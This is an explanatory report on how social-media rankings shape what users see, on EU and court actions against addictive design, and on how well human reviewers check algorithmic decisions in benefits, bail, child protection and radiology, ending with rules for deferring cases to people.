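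### Choosing someone else's ranking

On Bluesky, users can replace the company's ranking with someone else's. *Paper Skygest* (2026), about a feed that recommends academic papers, explains that when a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a server outside the company, and the server returns a ranked list of posts. Users can pin the feeds they like to a navigation bar.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of these feeds are available, some with tens of thousands of users. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) argues that they are the first widely used example of "middleware" for feeds, which is third-party ranking software that sits between a platform and its users.

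Choosing between feeds gives users a kind of control that no button can, because they can leave a feed whose aim they dislike without leaving the social network or losing their contacts. They can also compare the results without understanding the ranking formula. But most users choose between other people's rankings instead of setting their own, so much of the power moves from the platform to the feeds' creators. Bluesky's web application has no tool for building custom feeds, so creators depend on outside software. A feed may also stop working if its creator loses interest, and users have to trust an outside operator with information about when they open it.

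Outsiders can rearrange posts in a user's browser without the platform's cooperation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings this way on Facebook, X and Reddit. Between July and September 2024, 17,095 people installed its Chrome extension, but only 9,386 (55%) kept it for at least a week. The researchers recruited them through survey and market research companies and assigned their rankings at random, so people who chose their own ranking might keep it longer. The extension also works only on computers, not phones.

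### Can users steer by trial and error?

The case for letting users control their recommendations is that mistakes do little harm. A viewer who rejects a video by accident loses almost nothing, and viewers can try a setting for a day and change it back. A borrower can't experiment with loan refusals in this way. The TikTok results partly support this argument, since nine or ten presses were enough to remove most cooking videos from a feed, which would take about 20 seconds at two seconds per press.

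Trial and error works only if people use the controls, however, and optional tools often go unused. *Measuring Risk* (2026), a Knight-Georgetown Institute study of company documents, reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an optional feature reminding them to take a break. More people might use other controls, because a better feed is more appealing than a reminder to stop scrolling. Companies may also have reasons to keep a control weak. The study found that TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools cut use of the app by no more than 5%.

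A control that few people use can do little for the public as a whole, even if it works very well. Suppose a button removes 84% of unwanted videos for those who use it, but only 1% of people do. If everyone starts with the same number of unwanted videos, the total falls by 0.84%. A change to the default ranking that removed 5% of them for everyone would remove about six times as many.

Viewers also can't correct mistakes they never see, such as a good video that the ranking left out. Trial and error works worst for habits that people want to break, because their own viewing keeps leading the system to recommend more of the same. For these habits, a block or a fixed choice of feed is better than a button that the user has to keep pressing.

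Low use doesn't prove that people are content with the default. *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off*, published in 2024 by the campaign group People vs Big Tech, reports a YouGov poll. Saying yes in a poll is easy, and some of those people would miss their personalised feeds within a day. But until January 2026, a Dutch Instagram user who turned off the personalised feed had to turn it off again every time they opened the app, so low use at that time would be weak evidence of what people wanted.

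Fabbri asks whether people will use these controls once platforms make them effective. Meta has the data to answer this at least partly for the Netherlands. For more than two months, about 96% of its Dutch users had a lasting choice of feed, while about 4% still had the old design. If Meta chose the 4% more or less at random, comparing the share of each group that used the feed without profiling would show how much of the low use was due to the design.

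## Recommender systems: what the platform controls

A Dutch Instagram user can now leave the personalised feed for good, but nobody who stays in it can change what it is for. Every platform makes several decisions that no user setting reaches:

- the objective, such as more time in the app or more visits next month
- the weights that turn predicted clicks, replies and viewing time into a score
- the pool of eligible items, meaning what the platform removes or declines to recommend
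- the defaults for everyone who never opens the settings.

Users rarely see mistakes in the pool of eligible items. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of Meta's effects in Israel and Palestine. The review found that Meta's software flagged potentially rule-breaking posts at significantly higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew, a disparity that users could not have corrected through their settings. This was probably because Meta had a hostile-speech classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew.

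### How one weight reorders a feed

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking predicted ten types of engagement, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Suppose a platform uses just three predictions, with a weight of 1 for a like, 5 for a two-minute stay and either 10 or 2 for a reply:

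| Post | Like | Two-minute stay | Reply | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to a new bus timetable | 12% | 4% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Insult aimed at a political party | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The insult ranks first whenever the weight on replies is above 4.25. The engineers who chose a weight of 10 may have wanted to encourage conversations between friends, but an angry reply adds as much to the score as a friendly one.

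### Engagement and what users say they want

Ranking by engagement assumes that people engage with what they want to see. Milli and colleagues tested this on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (0.47 standard deviations, or SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD). An SD measures how widely ratings vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium. Participants wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less (0.18 SD). Twitter's tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time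 spent was a poor guide to whether people valued the political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the ten tweets each reader most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Many tweets had tied scores, and breaking ties in favour of the less hostile tweet greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

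The third list came from only about 20 tweets per person, while a platform can choose from far more. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Experiments on changing the ranking

Reactions to single tweets may fade, so researchers have also looked for changes in people's attitudes. The best-known early experiments, published in 2023, took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta recruited more than 20,000 people on each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Those people used the apps less and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change.

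That result seemed to suggest that ranking has little political effect, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. The study randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on for them moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect.

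The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and users tend to keep following such accounts after switching it off. Turning off personalised ranking may therefore leave much of its influence in place. People who had already chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off changed party loyalty or hostility between parties.

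Other researchers have moved particular posts instead of replacing the whole ranking. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X that *Science* published in 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week, a browser extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

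In the first experiment, with 727 people, those who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale. In the second, with 529 people, those who saw more flagged posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer flagged posts also lowered anger by five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions after the experiment. Time on the site, likes and reposts didn't change measurably.

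The six-month experiment in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* found a smaller effect. Its five alternative rankings together narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party. Of the two rankings with the clearest effects, one added reliable news and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce use. But participants reported slightly worse experiences, and their wellbeing and knowledge of the news didn't improve.

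The effects in both experiments amount to one or two points out of 100, and the 95% confidence interval for Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1-degree result runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Both teams equate their results to about two and a half to three years of the rise in American polarisation, which makes the effects sound larger than they are. But neither experiment covered phones or could show what would happen if creators changed their posts to suit a new ranking. A platform that changed the ranking for everyone might see a larger effect.

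### When recommendations stop being low-stakes

A shift of one or two points hardly matters to one person, but it could matter to an election. If a ranking changed the votes of one in 500 of a platform's ten million voters, it would change 20,000 votes, which could decide a close contest. Nobody could undo that result by adjusting their feed. These experiments show that rankings can change political views without most people noticing, though they don't show that rankings change votes. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74% of participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience.

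Weights also affect how easily outsiders can manipulate a feed. Suppose a network of fake accounts replies to a post until the model raises its predicted chance of a reply from 1% to 4%. This adds 0.3 to the post's score if replies have a weight of 10, but only 0.06 if they have a weight of 2. A platform can therefore make manipulation harder by giving less weight to actions that are easy to fake.

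Even a single feed can be high-stakes for some people, because the harm can be severe and hard to reverse. A teenager with an eating disorder may watch one weight-loss video after another. The European Commission, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), objects that TikTok's system interprets such viewing "as positive signs of interest and recommends more of the same". People who use an app compulsively, or who are ill, may be the least able to use its controls.

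If a platform has ten million teenage users and one in a thousand is vulnerable in this way, that is 10,000 people. To protect only them, the platform would have to identify them, which means profiling children's mental health. Limiting repetition for all teenagers avoids that profiling and makes little difference to the others.

### Rulings on addictive design

In one of several sets of preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission objected in February 2026 to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It found TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill (SCL, *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*). The Commission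 wants TikTok to change the basic design instead, for example by disabling infinite scroll and adding effective breaks.

In July it made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, says Meta could be fined up to $12 billion.

The Commission's November findings against TikTok go further, because they concern the ranking itself. The Commission accuses the company of failing to assess and reduce the risk that its feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm or body image. Officials called this the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed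 over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026) and can still respond before the Commission decides.

A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health through addictive design. She says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. In June 2026, a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) and Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

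The sum is tiny for either company, though similar claims could add up. The jury had to decide whether design had harmed one person, while the Commission is asking whether a company assessed and reduced a risk to all its users. The Commission's approach suits widespread harm better, because a regulator doesn't have to prove what caused each person's illness.

### Controls for harm spread over many people

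A platform can start by limiting what its ranking system optimises for. For example, it could ignore the time teenagers spend watching dieting videos, or show them no more than two such videos in every 50. A cap applies regardless of the ranking weights, but it depends on software that recognises the videos. If that software misses one in ten, a feed that would have contained 40 dieting videos in 100 will still contain at least eight: the four the software misses and the four the cap allows.

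Protective defaults address the problem that few people use optional tools. If autoplay is off by default for teenagers, they are protected without having to find the setting or persuade a parent to find it.

A staged release limits the damage from a bad update. The platform might show a new ranking to 1% of users, then 10%, and restore the old one if complaints or reports of self-harm content rise. On a platform with 50 million users, the first stage reaches 500,000 people. If the update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, about five of them would be affected, which is probably too few to notice, so staged releases are better for finding common problems than rare ones.

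To detect slow harms, a platform needs a holdout group, a random set of users who keep the old ranking for months while everyone else gets the new one. It needs months because users take about three months to adjust to a change, as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* notes. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, a simple comparison needs roughly 17,500 people in each group. Outside researchers struggle to recruit that many, and only 3,739 people answered the Challenge's final survey. But a platform with 45 million users could hold out 1% of them, or 450,000 people, and get 22,500 answers even if only one in 20 responded.

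Holdout groups still don't capture some effects of a ranking change, because their members see posts that creators wrote to suit the new ranking. Holdouts also raise an ethical problem when the change protects users, because the platform withholds it from some of the people who need it. For a change that reduces self-harm content, a short holdout or none would be better.

A company might not publish an unwelcome result, so outsiders need to check too. But Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an annual independent audit. Auditors could learn much more if they saw the weights, the change history and the holdout results as well as the finished feed.

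### Whose judgment should count?

Each of these controls lets someone other than the viewer shape what the viewer sees. The US government has criticised the EU's action against large technology companies as censorship, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*.

This objection is weak if it assumes that the alternative is a neutral feed. The platform already makes a judgment when it gives replies a weight of 10, and even chronological order favours accounts that post often. Ranking also affects users' own choices, since X's algorithm influenced which accounts people followed.

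The objection is much stronger against a ranking designed to change opinions. One of the eight features that Piccardi and colleagues' model checked posts for was opposition to bipartisanship, which is a legitimate political position. Their participants had agreed to an experiment, but a platform could demote such posts for everyone without saying so. A government that could order this would have power over its critics. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* replies that it aims to make conflict constructive, not to remove it, but people will disagree about which conflicts are constructive.

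Rules about how a feed works are easier to defend than rules about which opinions it promotes, because nobody has to judge a post's politics to switch off autoplay or test an update. The rabbit-hole case is harder, because a video about sadness may help a lonely teenager feel understood. Limiting how many such videos appear in a row, while keeping them all in search results, would be less restrictive than removing them. Adults could have the right to switch off that limit for themselves, but they shouldn't be able to switch off protections against fake accounts for everyone else.

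## Consequential decisions: what a human reviewer adds

Adults can switch off a limit on their own feed, but welfare claimants can't adjust the software that assesses their claims. As a safeguard, agencies, banks and courts usually have an official check the software's output and make the final decision. How much this helps depends largely on what information the official has that the software lacks.

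### One benefits claim, from score to signature

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $24,000 from January to June, loses the job and claims benefits from July to December. The agency's software receives one annual figure from the tax office and spreads it over twelve months, so it calculates an income of $2,000 a month. Because the worker declared no income after June, the software estimates a 90% risk of overpayment and drafts a letter demanding the money back, which an officer can sign or stop.

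The officer could catch the mistake by looking at payslips, which show when the job ended, a fact the software never received. In other cases the tax record might belong to someone else with the same name, or the circumstances might be unusual, as when an employer pays June's wages in August. The officer could also phone the worker and ask, which may be the quickest way to find out.

An officer who sees only the annual figure and the score can do none of these things and can only judge the same information again. Officers also need time. An officer who handles 60 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each, so one 15-minute phone call takes the time for two.

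### Reviewers who know more than the software

The best evidence that reviewers can add something comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The sample was 4,681. Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of reports as before.

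The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could spend more time on recent changes in the family. The gains came mostly in the more complex cases. The teams didn't simply follow the score or investigate high-scoring children more often.

For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not test an algorithm-only group, so they estimated how the algorithm would have done on its own. They conclude that the teams probably did better, but this comparison is weaker evidence than the fall in injuries, which they measured directly. Group discussion may also have helped, so a single officer with the same score might do less well.

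Radiologists also benefit from extra information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. In the main design, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each of the four combinations (*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, 2026). The clinical history improved their performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The August 2026 version of the paper reports the same results.

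Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 31%. If the AI's warning also multiplies the odds by four, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence arrives at 64%. But if the AI's warning was based on the same shadow, it may add nothing, in which case the probability is still 31%. A benefits officer makes the second mistake by counting past overpayments against a claimant when the score already includes them.

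A risk tool did little to help a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide at first hearings whether to release arrested people without payment or require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner et al., 2024) covers 1,891 of these hearings. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw the tool's recommendation, which was based largely on age and criminal history. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 25% when the judge had, but seeing it didn't change the judge's error rate.

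The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail from people who would not have offended. A large language model also did worse, though models have improved a lot since 2024. As Grimon and Mills point out, the trial covered only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

### What the older experiments found, and what 2026 adds

Reviewers who have no more information than a good tool usually do worse than the tool. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 people recruited online estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be rearrested. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people without the tool's prediction scored 0.756, people who saw it scored 0.786, and the tool alone scored 0.807. Fewer than a quarter of those who saw the predictions beat the tool, and people who felt more confident did worse.

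These participants, who weren't judges, read a short profile containing the tool's five inputs plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had almost no useful information that the tool lacked. The experiment is a fair test of review by an officer who sees only a summary screen, but not by one who can look at documents and talk to people.

Real judges may also care about things the tool doesn't predict. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies courts in Virginia, which began using risk scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Judges responded to the scores. Defendants just inside the low-risk group were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and neither incarceration nor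 reoffending clearly fell.

Part of the reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk. Using the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed the tool in every case. This leniency is a mistake only if the sole purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame.

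*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) and *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) are meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Both measure differences in standard deviations (SD).

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | 0.64 SD better | 0.53 SD better |
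| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 SD worse | 0.35 SD worse |

In the 2024 analysis, the pair did 0.46 SD better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and 0.54 SD worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment that showed both patterns, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the pair with 69%. With photographs of birds, people reached 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

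The 2026 results come from an almost entirely different set of studies, so they are good evidence that more capable AI hasn't solved the problem. More encouragingly, human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, and other features of those experiments may explain it.

Both sets of figures have limitations. AI agents selected and read the studies for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Comparing a human-AI pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone also makes the pair look slightly worse than it is, because the higher score is more likely to have been raised by chance.

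### Why review fails

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists twelve false assumptions about human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Six of them bear directly on the benefits officer:

| False assumption | The EDPS's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Software doesn't influence the reviewer's judgement | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score, although the decision was theirs |
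| Reviewers have the authority to disagree | An advisory group on the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change how the regulator used it |
| Reviewers have a workable way to override | Polish job-centre staff had heavy workloads, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides |
| Reviewers want what oversight is for | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme had targets that put the number of debt notices above their accuracy |
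| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse antidepressants when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight makes up for poor software | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |

Automation bias affects experts too. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

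*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. So when an agency improves its software, its officers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

As with coding agents' approval prompts, however, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that radiologists using AI to look for blood clots in the lungs agreed with 97.2% of its negative findings and 84.1% of its positive ones. The lower rate for positive findings shows that the radiologists were willing to disagree with the AI, but it doesn't show whether their disagreements were correct.

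Some reviewers notice an error and still let it through because signing is safer for them. A manager can trace the mistake to an officer who wrongly stops a repayment letter, but an officer who wrongly signs one can blame the software. Signing is also easier if only stopping a letter requires a written justification. Training officers to resist automation bias would not change these incentives.

The clearest example is Robodebt, which matched tax records against the income welfare recipients had reported and averaged annual income much as the software in the warehouse worker's case did. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review. The EDPS attributes this to internal policies and targets, since the staff had the power and understanding to intervene.

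An employer's interests can have the same effect without a formal target. The EDPS summarises experiments that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI without this protection. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

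### When overrides add unfairness

Reviewers can also correct errors more often for one group than for another. Suppose software wrongly refuses 200 applicants in each of two groups, and reviewers correct 60% of the errors in the first group but 30% in the second. Every override is right, and reviewers correct 45% of the errors overall, but 140 people in the second group remain wrongly refused, compared with 80 in the first. Without review, the two groups would have had the same number of wrongful refusals.

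Green and Chen similarly found in *Disparate Interactions* that participants raised their risk estimate above the tool's in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Participants appear to have reacted to prior arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the tool had already counted. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more likely to be lenient with high-risk white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score, although racial disparities didn't detectably grow statewide.

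*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the Dane County trial, suggested that the tool made the judge more lenient with women regardless of their risk, and stricter with men it rated as risky.

In the child protection trial, by contrast, teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, but when they had the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Only 4% of the sample was Black, so this result is uncertain, but it suggests that adding a reviewer doesn't always add bias. An agency can check whether its own reviewers add bias by recording whose scores they override as well as how many.

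### Designs that try to repair review

A second set of experiments, in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), compared several ways of presenting a tool's prediction. Of the online participants, 1,156 judged defendants and 732 judged loan applicants. In the table, a score of 0 means participants did no better than people without the tool, and 1 means they did as well as the tool alone.

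| Design | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| See the tool's prediction, then judge | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Judge first, then see the prediction and revise | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| See the prediction, judge, then learn what really happened | 0.01 | 0.33 |

**Judging first** worked best. It also made the tool's influence more equal between Black and white defendants. When the tool predicted a higher risk than people would have, it influenced judgements of Black defendants more, by 0.38 on a scale where 1 means relying entirely on the tool. Judging first cut this gap to 0.07. Some of the gain came from practice, because seeing the tool's answers improved people's first guesses on later cases. But judging first takes longer. If each first judgement takes three minutes, an officer with 60 claims a day needs three more hours.

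Telling people the outcome after each case made their predictions worse, apparently because they began to predict 0% or 100% too often. If a defendant with a 20% risk of reoffending does reoffend, that doesn't show the 20% was wrong, but people can easily react as if it did.

**Showing reasons or uncertainty** has had mixed results. In Green and Chen's experiments, explanations did no better than the prediction alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though the analysis can't establish that the explanations caused those gains. The antidepressant study of 220 clinicians shows the danger of an explanation that is easy to accept.

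An explanation is probably most useful when the reviewer can check it against facts they know. If it shows that the system calculated monthly income by dividing an annual income of $24,000 by twelve, anyone who knows that the job ended in June can see the mistake. The benefits officer can't check an explanation like "Income history contributed 40% of the score" in this way.

**A second reader** can either review the first reader's decision or judge the case separately. The EDPS recommends separate judgements when the first opinion might influence the second, but reports no measured gains from either arrangement. The earlier illustrative loan figures show how much the details could matter. In that example, one reviewer caught half of the software's errors and wrongly overrode 3% of its correct decisions. Suppose the second reader is equally good and the two make mistakes independently.

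| Arrangement | Loss prevented per application | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | $75 | $77 |
| Two readers, either of whom can override | $113 | $152 |
| Two readers, who must agree to override | $38 | $42 |
| A second reader who checks only the first reader's overrides | $38 | $23 |

Only the last arrangement is worth its cost, because it removes most wrong overrides and uses little of the second reader's time. But it makes disagreeing with the software harder than agreeing with it, which is what went wrong in Poland. An agency that adopted it would have to make sure officers didn't stop proposing overrides. Two readers who see the same score are also likely to miss some of the same errors, so the $113 is probably too high.

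**Prompts to check** keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. Airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, then tells the screener whether they spotted each one. A benefits agency could similarly add one fictional claim with a known error to every 50 real ones, for about 2% more work. The EDPS recommends the airport method but doesn't report how much it improves detection. The method may also work less well for benefits claims than for luggage. A weapon is visible in the image, but an officer may need to phone the claimant to find an error, which isn't possible if the claimant is fictional.

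### When the software is better than the reviewer

All these designs assume that a reviewer can improve on the software at least sometimes. Evidence from medicine challenges that assumption. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported a study in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

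If a physician reviewing the AI's diagnoses of the hard cases wrongly changed 10% of the correct ones, accuracy would fall by 8.3 percentage points. The AI's errors make up 17% of cases, so the physician would have to correct almost half of them to offset that loss. Physicians who solve 36% of all the cases alone will probably solve a smaller share of the ones the AI gets wrong, which are likely to be harder. If the physician wrongly changed only 2% of the correct diagnoses, correcting a tenth of the errors would be enough. A physician who rarely overrules the AI could therefore still help, but one who overrules it as freely as they would a junior colleague would probably harm patients.

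The study doesn't show that physicians add nothing in a real hospital. A simulated case contains only the information written into it, while a physician in the room may notice that a patient is confused or is hiding how much they drink. The study also compared physicians with the AI rather than testing them as reviewers of the AI's work.

It may be better for people to supply information than to second-guess the result. A physician would examine the patient and record the findings for the AI to use in its diagnosis. A benefits officer would confirm the dates of employment, ask the worker for an explanation and correct the record, and the software would then recalculate the risk. This fits the 2026 finding about dividing up the work and Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that, unless radiologists stop misreading the AI's evidence, each case should usually go to a radiologist alone or to the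 AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

The officer would still need the power to override the recalculated result, but would have to give a reason. A fact that the software can't represent or a legal ground for leniency would count, but a general feeling that the score looks too low would not.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Accuracy is how often decisions match the facts. A decision can be accurate without being legitimate. Legitimacy requires the decision-maker to have lawful authority and to act for reasons it can defend in public. Software might correctly predict more overpayments in one neighbourhood, but most people would object if an agency stopped someone's benefits because of what their neighbours did. Accountability means a particular person or organisation has to explain the decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. The right to be heard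 means the affected person can put their case to someone who can change the outcome.

Many government decisions have to balance risk against other goals, as Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Risk scores can distort these decisions. A judge who sees a precise score beside a vague principle such as mercy may give the score too much weight, so better predictions could make the decision worse.

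Still, most of these values don't require an official to approve every decision. A legislature can decide whether youth should count in a person's favour, and an agency can accept responsibility for what its software does. The right to be heard is the hardest to satisfy without a person, but the warehouse worker has not been heard if the officer who signs the letter hasn't spoken to them or has no power to stop it.

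In the worker's case, a hearing also makes the decision more accurate, because the worker knows when the job ended. The conflict arises when the software is more accurate than the reviewer even after everyone has been heard. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and its software gets 2% wrong while officers with the final say get 3% wrong. Human sign-off then adds 1,000 wrong decisions a year. Some people would accept those errors to have a human decide, but the 1,000 claimants have a strong argument against it. Phoning claimants before demanding money, and letting the software recalculate from what they say, would preserve most of the value of a hearing at a much lower cost and reach people who would never appeal.

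A reviewer can also be blamed for a system they couldn't control. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish between people who can only stop a process, people who make one choice at the end of it, and people who contribute throughout. They favour the third because it gives human values the most influence and makes the process easier to explain. But it makes responsibility harder to assign, since the person and the machine have each shaped the result many times.

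A benefits officer who had the payslips, enough time and the authority to stop the letter should be held responsible for signing it. If the agency gave the officer seven and a half minutes, no payslips and a target for how many letters to sign, the agency should be held responsible instead.

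## Consequential decisions: choosing which cases go to a person

If software decided three quarters of the benefits officer's 60 daily claims by itself, the officer could spend half an hour on each of the other 15. A rule by which software passes a case to a person instead of deciding it is called deferral. It works in three steps:

1. The model produces a decision and a confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that the decision is correct.
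2. If the confidence reaches a set threshold, the decision takes effect.
3. If it doesn't, a person decides the case.

### Where to set the threshold

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the standard rule for when software should abstain. Let the loss from an error be 1 and the loss from passing a case on be c. If the software's confidence is q, the average loss from letting it decide is 1 − q. It should therefore decide when 1 − q is at most c, or equivalently when q is at least 1 − c. If the loss from passing a case on is a tenth of the loss from an error, the threshold is 90%.

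Chow's rule assumes the same penalty for passing on any case, but people are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of software that is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. Under Chow's rule, the software would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the software should decide, even though its prediction is uncertain.

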